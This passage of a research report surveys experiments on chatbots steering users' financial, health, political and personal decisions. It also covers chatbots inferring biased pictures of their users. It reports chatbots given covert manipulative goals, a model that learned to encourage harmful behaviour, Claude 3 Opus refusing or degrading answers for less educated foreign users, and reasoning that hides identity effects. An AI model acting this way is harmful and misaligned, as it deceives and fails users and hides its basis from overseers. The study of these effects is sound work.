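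Even people who did well alone were easy to mislead. Among investors who had invested enough for B to be the better choice, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot with no stated owner promoted A. Some of the 88% may have been right by luck, because B also had the lower management fee, which people often look for. Honest advice greatly helped the people who most needed it, the investors for whom A was better. Only 28% of them chose correctly without advice, compared with 74% when the same chatbot promoted A.

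Medical advice can be just as hard to check. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false health information more believable. Their 477 participants thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received an answer containing false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational.

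Liao and Sundar attribute this to a common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The assumption makes people wary, and a conversational style made them apply it less. That style isn't evidence that the medical claim is true, so a friendly but mistaken assistant can gain trust it hasn't earned.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people were given a small warning icon, a button they had to click, an optional button, or nothing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. Some of them may already have been suspicious, so the button probably didn't cause all of the drop in trust. The researchers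 measured how credible people found the advice, but not whether they would refuse chemotherapy because of it.

Outside the laboratory, people may check less often. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 cross-checked the chatbot's answers, and 30 followed its advice. People were less likely to cross-check or follow advice from chatbots than from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The sample is small, and habits may have changed since.

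Telling people to trust chatbots less would not solve the problem, because the best level of trust depends on whether the chatbot is right, which the user can't tell. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but trust helped when the first answer was right.

### How easily beliefs move

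Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest comparison of conversation subjects, with experiments in Britain, the United States and India. In every conversation, they gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the covert goal of making people support or oppose a policy, put more money into a safe or a risky fund, or prefer one of two nutritional supplements. They told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. People exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot, while the comparison group read one-sided cards.

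Besides flips across the midpoint, the researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed with the chatbot moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. They also tested whether people would act on their final view. Participants could sign a petition, or ask to consult a financial or health adviser about the option they had chosen. They could then give up some of their bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen mix of funds, or try the supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

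The percentages in the table below come from the published counts for all three countries combined. The odds ratios in brackets compare each chatbot with the cards, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot with a covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped | Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05*) | 65% (3.44*) |
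| | Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83*) | 49% (2.10*) |
| | Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42*) |
| Belief strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% (3.53*) | 49% (4.76*) |
| | Public policy | 47% | 55% (1.39*) | 56% (1.46*) |
| | Health | 58% | 50% (0.73*) | 59% (1.04) |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Finance | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| | Public policy | 34% | 39% (1.25*) | 40% (1.34*) |
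| | Health | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Committed money | Finance | 52% | 60% (1.38*) | 62% (1.52*) |
| | Public policy | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| | Health | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In finance, for example, the chatbot with manipulative tactics flipped 327 people and failed to flip 175, for odds of 327/175, or 1.87. The cards flipped 153 and failed to flip 282, for odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second, before rounding, gives the odds ratio of 3.44.

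Compared with the cards, the chatbots had the most effect on financial beliefs and the least on health beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. The effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, the share of people who flipped their belief rose by 27 to 30 percentage points with the chatbots, but the share who invested their bonus rose by only 8 to 10. In health, neither kind of action increased significantly.

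The low result for health partly reflects how persuasive the health cards were. When the chatbot used manipulative tactics, more people flipped on health than on public policy, and more people's beliefs strengthened on health than on finance. But the health cards also changed many people's beliefs. They looked like reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards or the search results on the policy cards. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbot had little more effect on health beliefs than the reviews did, but it can't show that those beliefs are hard to change.

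People also rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A model with weaker safeguards might have changed people's beliefs more.

The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, consult an adviser or commit money. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and donate. These comparisons combine people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, and the policies and funds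 differed between countries, so they do not show that the chatbot itself had more influence in one country than another.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more belief change. In the public policy experiments, the chatbot used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to do so and 8.8% when it wasn't. But it reversed the beliefs of 49% of people with the instructions and 46% without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On finance, the instructions made the chatbot significantly more likely to strengthen people's beliefs, but not to reverse them. On health, they made both more likely, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations.

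The type of cue may matter more than the number. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group or casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more. These are correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. The counts are also approximate, because the language model that produced them was 57% accurate on difficult examples and 95% accurate on clear ones. Even so, a developer who trains a model to avoid threats and guilt cannot assume it has become less persuasive.

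In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, each participant considered three scenarios about either purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and a clothes shop) or personal problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work). Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist, an unnecessarily expensive one, or a cheap one with a costly subscription. The harmful responses to personal problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

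People rated the options before and after at least ten exchanges with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help them. The manipulative version earned points for steering them towards a particular harmful option, and the third did too but also had a list of psychological tactics. A shift counted as harmful if someone moved from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

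| Assistant | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The figures above come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives different figures for purchases with the first two assistants, but those don't fit the paper's reported effect sizes.

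Harmful shifts were more common for purchases than for personal problems with all three assistants, including the one that was trying to help. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible on financial matters, perhaps because they see AI as objective. But the manipulative assistant increased harmful shifts by similar amounts, 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for personal problems, and the standardised effect was the same size for both. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that personal problems are safer to discuss with a chatbot that has a hidden goal.

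The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people shifted. Both manipulative assistants already had each participant's personality traits and were told to reason about that person's beliefs, desires and emotions. The neutral assistant also had the personality traits, so the experiment can't show how much any of this information added.

In conversations about purchases, people with lower self-esteem were significantly more likely to make harmful shifts. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also appeared to be at greater risk, but these differences could have been due to chance. In conversations about personal problems, people who felt more strongly bound by social norms such as returning favours did better. The researchers excluded anyone with a mental or physical illness, so the results don't cover some of the people who might be at greatest risk.

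The steering was also harder to notice when people discussed personal problems. Some participants mentioned, without being asked, that the assistant might have an ulterior motive. For purchases, 13.2% of those with the manipulative assistant did so, as did 28.9% of those whose manipulative assistant also had the tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, not significantly more than the 2.5% with the neutral assistant. At least three-quarters of participants in every group called their assistant helpful.

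Health beliefs can also change when nobody has a hidden objective. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* measured students' misconceptions before and after they talked to ChatGPT. Misconceptions about flu vaccination fell by about half a point, while those about climate change stayed the same, perhaps because they started lower. Open argument can change political views a lot, but eight weeks of covert argument barely changed them, so the setting can matter as much as the subject.

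### Acts that are hard to undo

The subject on which a chatbot changes the most minds is not necessarily the one on which it does the most harm. A simple estimate of the total harm from steering on a subject is

$$H = N \times s \times \Delta p \times L.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who ask, $s$ is the share of them whom the chatbot steers, $\Delta p$ is the additional share of those steered who act on the bad advice, and $L$ is the average unrecoverable loss per person who acts on it. Persuasion experiments mostly measure $\Delta p$, or a change in belief that might lead to it.

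Suppose a shopping assistant changes what 34 in 100 users buy, and each of those 34 loses $3. The average harm is about $1 per user. Now suppose a health assistant persuades only 1 in 1,000 users to delay cancer treatment, and that person's loss is equivalent to $1 million. The average harm is $1,000 per user, even though the shopping assistant changes 340 times as many decisions. An experiment with a few hundred people would easily detect the shopping assistant's effect but almost certainly miss the health assistant's.

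In the Bayreuth experiment, the chatbot had a large effect on which provider people chose, but an investor who put in 50 or 100 units and chose the worse provider lost only about 2% of the fund's final value. In real life, funds often charge fees every year. An investment of £10,000 that grows by 5% a year becomes about £43,200 after 30 years, but only about £37,500 if a higher fee reduces growth to 4.5%. The investor could switch funds at any time, but might not discover the problem for decades.

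For ethical reasons, Akbulut and colleagues could not test the most dangerous health decisions. Their participants chose between invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up at most a small bonus. A person can stop taking a supplement that makes them groggy, but someone who takes ginger instead of having chemotherapy may not get another chance at treatment. The result that health beliefs moved least therefore provides little evidence of how the severity of harm compares across subjects.

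Damage to a relationship often builds up slowly. Avoiding a friend once on a chatbot's advice does little harm, but a user who keeps taking that advice may lose the friend, who could have questioned what the chatbot was telling them. In the most serious cases, such as those involving delusions, the user may be unable to undo the damage.

A voter can't take back a vote after an election, but one vote seldom decides the result, so the harm to each person may be slight even when the combined effect is large. Most shopping mistakes are easier to correct because people can return the goods, although a subscription may keep charging someone who has forgotten it.

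### How many people ask

Even rare harm affects many people if enough people ask chatbots for advice. Greubel and colleagues cite a July 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors, in which 54% had used AI for information about investments and 43% said they would use it to decide where to invest. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, from early 2025 or before, 21% of respondents had used chatbots for health information. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't tell from them whether people ask more often about money or health.

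The number of conversations per person also matters, since a chatbot has more chances to influence someone on a subject they raise every week.

### Comparing the five subjects

The evidence of risk is strongest for money. Companies have a clear motive, customers find the products hard to compare, and chatbots greatly changed people's choices in every experiment described here that involved funds. Conversations about health could do the individual more harm, but it would be unethical to run an experiment measuring how often chatbots talk people into dangerous decisions. Personal relationships deserve more study because people seldom noticed the steering and may return to the subject many times. Chatbots have large effects on shopping, but the losses are mostly small. The main danger in politics is to the collective result.

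| Subject | Who gains from steering | Can the user check the advice? | How easily do beliefs move? | Can the user undo the act? | How many people ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Banks, fund companies and brokers | With difficulty: 64% found the better provider without help | Very easily in experiments | Often, but losses may grow unnoticed for years | Many: 54% of investors in a British survey had used AI for information |
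| Health | Clinics and sellers of treatments | With difficulty, without a doctor | Chatbots added least to the effect of cards, but the cards were persuasive | Sometimes not at all | 21% in an early survey; current share unclear |
| Politics | Parties, campaigns and governments | Partly, through news and opposing arguments | Easily in an open argument, hardly at all over weeks of covert argument | Not until the next election | Unclear, and a given policy may seldom come up |
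| Relationships | Companies that profit from continued use | With difficulty, because the chatbot hears only one side | Easily: harmful shifts rose from 13% to about 42% | Sometimes, but lost trust is slow to rebuild | Unclear, but the same person may ask often |
| Shopping | Sellers and platforms | Partly, through reviews and price comparisons | Very easily, for purchases and e-books alike | Usually, by returning the goods | Unclear |

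## How bias in the inferred picture of a user increases harm

Two people can ask a chatbot the same question about money or health and face different risks because the chatbot has formed different pictures of them. Suppose the nervous saver mentions that they grew up in a village and like fishing and repairing old cars. The chatbot might assume they have little schooling when they have a physics degree. If they did leave school early, the chatbot might infer this correctly and give them a poorer answer because of it. It may also have picked up a political slant in training, which it presents in whatever form suits its picture of the saver. More accurate guesses would prevent the mistake about the physics degree, but wouldn't help users who get poorer answers because of a correct guess.

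### Stereotyped guesses about who the user is

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested how easily stereotypes change a model's picture of its user. The researchers wrote templates for 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. Some conversations mentioned only neutral things, such as bread, while others mentioned things people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. The researchers used linear probes to read the model's picture of the user from its internal activity.

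When users had not mentioned their race, the probe for Gemma classified them as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian content. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked "What is my race?", but when one user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Users therefore can't reliably find out what a chatbot has inferred about them by asking it.

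Users who stated their identity at the start had some protection, but when they later mentioned things associated with another gender, the probe showed Llama assigning them the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The effect was stronger in Gemma. For example, when white users mentioned things stereotypically associated with other races, Gemma's probe rated the stereotyped group as more likely than the one the user had stated.

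These percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary use. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on stated traits work badly on natural conversations. The Llama and Gemma probes used here were also biased toward classifying the user as a child in neutral conversations.

Real conversations give a model much less evidence about the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, to predict the traits of users in 7,481 real conversations. They compared its predictions with a rule that always picks the most common group. Kimi scored higher than the rule on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. On education, Kimi scored 33 out of 100 and the rule scored 60.

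Kimi guessed "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often, and such mistakes affect some users more than others. For example, a system that assumes everyone is a native speaker is wrong only about non-native speakers. Small models also seem to have a default user. When Holmov and colleagues averaged three models' guesses about thousands of users, the result was a European man with a middle income and no interest in politics. People who differ from this default have more to correct, although the models had low confidence in most of these guesses and the average partly reflects who wrote the conversations.

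Some models recognise individuals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, passes the user's email address to the model. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, used this to present Claude with 280 identities, including well-known figures in AI, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, Claude said what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would actually do it. Its confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower when the user was a well-known AI figure.

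Differences between individuals were larger. On borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes, Claude treated the linguist Emily Bender with suspicion 14 points more often than it did an ordinary user. It treated Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, with suspicion 7 points less often.

Claude rarely mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning. Across 24 models from several companies, such mentions have become rarer while the changes in behaviour have persisted. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning and the newest Claude and GPT models in under 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 63%. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether the user's identity affected an answer. The study tested famous names and employers, so it can't show how models treat demographic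 groups. A model's refusals also depend partly on the intentions it attributes to the user.

### Worse answers for people the system reads correctly

Street warned that users could receive unequal information if a chatbot adapts to what it thinks they know. The survey uses "sandbagging" for a tendency to give less accurate answers to people who seem less knowledgeable or less able to judge them. (Other researchers use the word for a model that hides its abilities during a test.)

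The best-known evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. In one comparison, they varied the user's country and education but kept the hobbies and wording nearly the same. The table gives the share of correct answers.

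| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude lost little accuracy when the user was either Iranian or less educated, but it lost 26 points when the user was both. Testing one trait at a time would have missed most of this drop. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this comparison. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy.

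Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. It told a man from a Russian village that a question about ovulation didn't match his interests, which included fishing and folk music. Asked how to invest to beat inflation, it replied in broken English that people in "my village" don't worry about such complicated matters, so the saver who most needed an explanation would have got none.

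Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that prejudice in the training data may be one cause. Training for approval may be another, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes. They tested neither explanation. They also acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. In some replies, Claude seems to have played the person in the biography instead of helping that person, so some of the lost accuracy may come from confusion about the task.

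More recent tests have found smaller and less consistent differences. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate Chinese speakers' real requests for writing help into English at different levels of skill. They sent 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for a feature such as vocabulary or organisation raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. If each step has the same effect, going from the worst vocabulary to the best would add 0.1 to 0.4 points.

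The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but badly organised prompts led to weaker replies. This could happen even if the models inferred nothing about the user, because a muddled request contains less usable information. Either way, people who use a chatbot because their English is poor get less help. The scores are approximate, because the language model that graded the replies agreed only moderately with human graders.

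The way a model learns a user's identity can affect its answers as much as the identity itself. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who said they were Black with users who wrote their instruction in African American English. When users stated the identity, two small open models refused more often and gave answers less similar to a reference text. When users wrote in the dialect, the models refused almost nothing and gave answers closer to the reference than with standard English, but they filtered negative content less, especially on politics and religion. A developer who tested only stated identities would have found that the models were too cautious, but missed that they were not cautious enough with the dialect.

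Those dialect prompts were synthetic. Haq and Saldías also describe earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models praised African Americans when someone named the group but judged people harshly for writing in the dialect. A model trained to speak well of a group may still treat its members badly.

### Small gaps between groups, large gaps between people

All these experiments made the user's identity or language unusually obvious. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues instead used about 34,500 real conversations from people who had separately reported their age, gender and other traits. They added questions about benefits, medicine, law, politics or salary to the end of each conversation and recorded how three open models answered.

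Many differences between groups were statistically significant, but all were small. Where salary suggestions differed significantly, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the other subjects, at most two answers out of 50 changed. But two individual conversations could lead to salary suggestions that differed by $20,000, or to different answers on half the questions.

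The topic of the earlier conversation explained most of this variation. Llama suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searching or a tight budget. With the same symptoms, people who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor than people who had asked for creative writing.

Some differences between groups arise from what their members talk about. Younger people talk about job searching more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower salary suggestions. This can happen without the model inferring their age. Instructing the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

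The questions hadn't arisen naturally in these conversations, and the models had to answer them with a single number or a yes or no. A person who could ask follow-up questions might get better advice. But the study is the best available check on the experiments with biographies, and it suggests that those experiments overstate how much ordinary users suffer because of their group. It also found that looking for work lowers the salary estimate a user gets, at a time when they urgently need a good one. Comparisons of group averages would miss this risk.

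### A slant in the model's own views

A developer who trains a chatbot on human preferences usually begins by training a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices which replies they prefer and then scores the chatbot's replies on their behalf. If its scores favour some people's opinions, training can pass the preference on. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models using 493 questions from American opinion polls. Elle turned each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of people. For questions whose answers form a scale, the match is

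$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{D(q)}{N-1}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of possible answers to a question, and $D(q)$ is how many steps along the scale a group's opinions would have to move, on average, to match the model's. A perfect match scores 1. A question with four possible answers, where opinions would have to move 0.6 steps, contributes $1 - 0.6/3 = 0.8$.

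The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models. On average, the models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group did not remove the bias. The order matters because training depends on which of two replies scores higher, not on the size of the score.

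These reward models therefore represented less educated users' opinions relatively well, though Claude 3 Opus gave such users the least accurate science answers. Having one's views reflected and getting correct information are separate benefits. Elle didn't test chatbots trained with these reward models, so the slant could have weakened or changed before reaching users. But a slant can reach users, as GPT-4o's apparently did in the conversations about feminism.

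In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2024) concluded that politically biased models can influence people's decisions as well as their stated opinions. Participants discussed political topics with the models and gave personal opinions and decisions. Earlier experiments had often used fixed texts and impersonal tasks, which may make people easier to influence because their own values aren't involved.

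Tailoring answers to each user can make a political slant harder to notice. In the study of real conversations, the models gave more liberal answers to political questions after a user had mentioned racism or the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale*, and more conservative answers after a conversation about immigration policy or about pets. One of the questions was whether countries with single-payer healthcare have had longer waits for critical surgery than the United States, and the answer to that shouldn't depend on whether the user has talked about pets. Each user sees only one version of the answer and may assume it is neutral. An auditor who asks a chatbot the same question with no conversation history may see a version that few users get.

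### How errors about users add up

Suppose a chatbot's advice does 1 unit of harm to a user it reads correctly and 10 units to a user it misreads. If it misreads a share $m$ of a group, the average harm is

$$H = (1-m) \times 1 + m \times 10 = 1 + 9m.$$

If the chatbot misreads 5% of a group, the group's average harm is 1.45 units. If it misreads 20% of a second group, that group's average is 2.8, almost twice as much, even though the chatbot follows the same rule for everyone. If the second group also got worse advice when the chatbot read them correctly, and that advice did 2 units of harm instead of 1, their average would rise to $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.6$.

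When a chatbot misjudges a user, the user's replies can strengthen the error. Suppose the chatbot thinks there is a 60% chance that the saver with the physics degree is a beginner (odds of 1.5), so it explains interest rates in the simplest terms. It expects beginners to ask a basic follow-up question 80% of the time and experts 40% of the time, so each basic question doubles the odds. After two such questions, the odds are $1.5 \times 2 \times 2 = 6$, or a probability of 86%. But the simple explanation may well prompt basic questions from experts too. If experts who receive it ask them as often as beginners do, the questions are not evidence that the saver is a beginner, and the estimate should have stayed at 60%.

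Memory can preserve such errors, since some of the notes ChatGPT saves about users are poorly supported. Feelings and beliefs also change quickly, as Street points out, so even a correct note can become wrong.

Giving a model more notes about a user doesn't necessarily make its picture of that user more individual. A small test in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a user's demographic profile, then added notes about that person's values, such as a distrust of government. With the notes, the homogenisation rate, which measures how far the model blurred the differences between individuals, rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The notes may have repeated what the demographic profile already implied, and the test covered only one model.

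Suppose the chatbot's memory never drops an error, and that in each new conversation the chatbot misreads 5% of the people it has read correctly so far in one group and 20% in the other. After $t$ conversations, the chatbot has misread a share $1 - 0.95^t$ of the first group and $1 - 0.8^t$ of the second. Now suppose instead that the chatbot asks users about its guess before relying on it, and that four in five misread users correct it.

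| Situation | Average harm, 5% error rate | Average harm, 20% error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conversation, nothing stored | 1.45 | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| Fifth conversation, errors stored | 3.04 | 7.05 | 4.01 |
| Any conversation, chatbot asks first | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.27 |

If the chatbot stores its errors, the gap between the two groups triples by the fifth conversation. The gap would eventually shrink, but only because the chatbot would have misread almost everyone in both groups. Asking users removes four-fifths of the gap, though most users will find the question unnecessary.

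All the numbers in this example are invented. The evidence supports the assumption that error rates differ between groups, since models guess the most common group too often. There is less evidence for the assumption that a misreading does ten times as much harm. If wrong guesses about age or gender usually did that much harm, the study of real conversations would probably have found larger gaps between groups. Mistakes about someone's debts or state of mind could do far more harm than mistakes about their age, but none of these studies measured that.

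### When treating everyone alike does harm

A chatbot that ignored differences between its users would still have to write its answers for an assumed reader, who would probably resemble the default user. Some differences also change what a good answer is. Advice on cutting calories may help one person but endanger another with an eating disorder. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) examines this case by pairing real questions from an eating disorder support forum with biographies that vary the user's vulnerability, body size, gender and race, and scoring the safety of three models' replies.

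Inference can protect people even when it is often wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who ask about fasting have an eating disorder, and the standard answer does each of them 50 units of harm, an average of 1 unit per person asking. If a chatbot spots 16 of the 20 and gives them a safer answer, 4 people are still harmed, and the average falls to 0.2 units. If it also gives the cautious answer to 49 people who didn't need it, and this does each of them 1 unit of harm, the average rises to about 0.25. That is still a quarter of the original harm, even though 49 of the 65 people the chatbot treated as vulnerable were not.

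The calculation depends on mistakes doing little harm, and they do much more when a chatbot acts on its guesses. Street imagines an assistant that takes a user's complaints about their boss as a wish to resign and sends the resignation email. A chatbot can also use its ability to spot vulnerable people against them. The model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it for doing so.

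A chatbot's explanations can usually vary with the user, but there is much less reason for it to change what it reveals. The saver who left school early may need a plainer explanation of a fund's fees than an economist would, but should hear about the same fees. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a method intended to keep the quality of an answer's content the same across users' identities. A rule like this would have stopped Claude 3 Opus from refusing to discuss inflation with a villager, while still allowing it to use shorter words.

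### Letting users see and correct their profile

Users are well placed to correct a chatbot that has misread them, and the dashboard for Llama-2-Chat let them do so directly. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether such corrections could overcome stereotypes by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the identity the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, that identity was the model's top guess in more than 77% of cases for every group, and in all cases for many groups. When they made the adjustment too strong, the reply contained only the name of the group.

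The researchers had less success in removing a model's guess about a user. When the user had stated no identity, they pushed the model towards having no information about it, but its answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. With current methods, users may have to reveal who they are to stop a chatbot from guessing, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to keep their ethnicity or income private.

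An incomplete profile is also of little use, and ChatGPT's list of sources may be incomplete. A list of saved notes wouldn't include a guess that exists only in the model's internal activity, and no profile would show users that talking about a luxury holiday had raised the model's estimate of their salary. For an important question, asking again in a new conversation with memory switched off and comparing the answers may help more than checking a profile.

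*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how outsiders can sometimes recover the information a personalised assistant has stored about a user from the choices the assistant makes. Auditors could perhaps use a similar method to check whether a published profile leaves anything out, but snoopers could use it too. Defences that weakened the influence of the stored information made it harder to recover, but could also remove useful personalisation.

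Some people will correct their profiles more readily than others. In the example with two groups, suppose four in five misread users still correct the error in the group with the 5% error rate, but only two in five in the other group do, perhaps because the question is in a language they read poorly. Average harm is then 1.09 in the first group and 2.08 in the second. The gap falls from 1.35 to 0.99, whereas it would fall to 0.27 if four in five corrected the error in both groups. A plain question when the guess matters, such as "Have you invested before?", would probably reach more people than a settings page.

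Letting users view and correct their profiles doesn't help those whom the system has read correctly but treats worse. A villager who opened their profile and found "little formal education" would have no error to fix and no way of knowing that other people were getting better answers. Developers can find such differences by asking the same question with different profiles attached. The results so far suggest that these test profiles should combine traits, sometimes imply the user's identity instead of stating it, and include real conversation histories as well as invented biographies. Developers should also ask the model political questions after conversations on unrelated subjects, because a slant that appears only after an unrelated remark, such as a mention of the user's dog, won't appear in any profile.

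## How to measure the spread of outcomes across users

A developer who finds that a chatbot treats some users differently still needs to know what happens to those users. Most persuasion experiments report an average belief shift, which can be the same whether everyone's beliefs changed a little or a few people's changed a lot. The people whose beliefs changed a lot are the most likely to be harmed.

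### An average shift of 3.3 points

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people from the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, had five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. The statement for the investing question was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

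The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. In four groups, the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The goal was harmful in two of these groups, such as making the user depend on the chatbot, and good for the user in the other two. In the last two groups, the chatbot had no hidden goal. Within each pair of groups, one group's chatbot had a profile of the user's background, personality and values.

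Across the whole sample, people moved an average of 3.3 points towards agreeing with the statement, which sounds negligible. The median (the shift of the person in the middle) was close to zero. But the standard deviation was about 22 points. If the shifts followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, the share of people who moved at least 30 points towards the statement would be

$$P(\Delta b \geq 30) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{30 - 3.3}{22}\right) \approx 0.11.$$

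Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below a point $z$ standard deviations above its average. By the same method, about 6.5% would have moved at least 30 points the other way. That is roughly 116 people in one direction and 67 in the other.

The bell curve is only an approximation. A median near zero with a higher average suggests that many people barely moved while a smaller number moved a lot towards agreement. The average also combines results from chatbots with harmful goals, good goals and no goals, and their effects may partly cancel out.

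### How much of the spread is noise

More than one person in six changed their rating by 30 points, but we can't conclude that the chatbots caused all of these changes. People who rate the same statement twice on a scale of 0 to 100 often choose different numbers, even if nobody has talked to them in between. They may read the statement differently the second time or place the slider carelessly.

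To find out how large this variation is, researchers need a control group that gives both ratings without having a conversation. If noise and persuasion are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} + \sigma^2_{\text{persuasion}}.$$

The table applies this to a total standard deviation of 22 points. It assumes a bell curve and a control group whose average rating doesn't change.

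| Standard deviation in the control group | Standard deviation due to persuasion | People whom persuasion moved at least 30 points towards the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 11% |
| 15 | 16.1 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 9.2 | 0.2% |

All six groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show which row is closest to the truth. The groups whose chatbot had no hidden goal help measure the goal's effect, but their ratings also include the effect of an ordinary conversation.

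The DISARM experiment suggests that noise may be large. Its warning tags removed most of the average shift but did little to narrow the spread. Either the tags failed to protect some people, or most of the spread had little to do with the steering.

### Predicting whose belief will move

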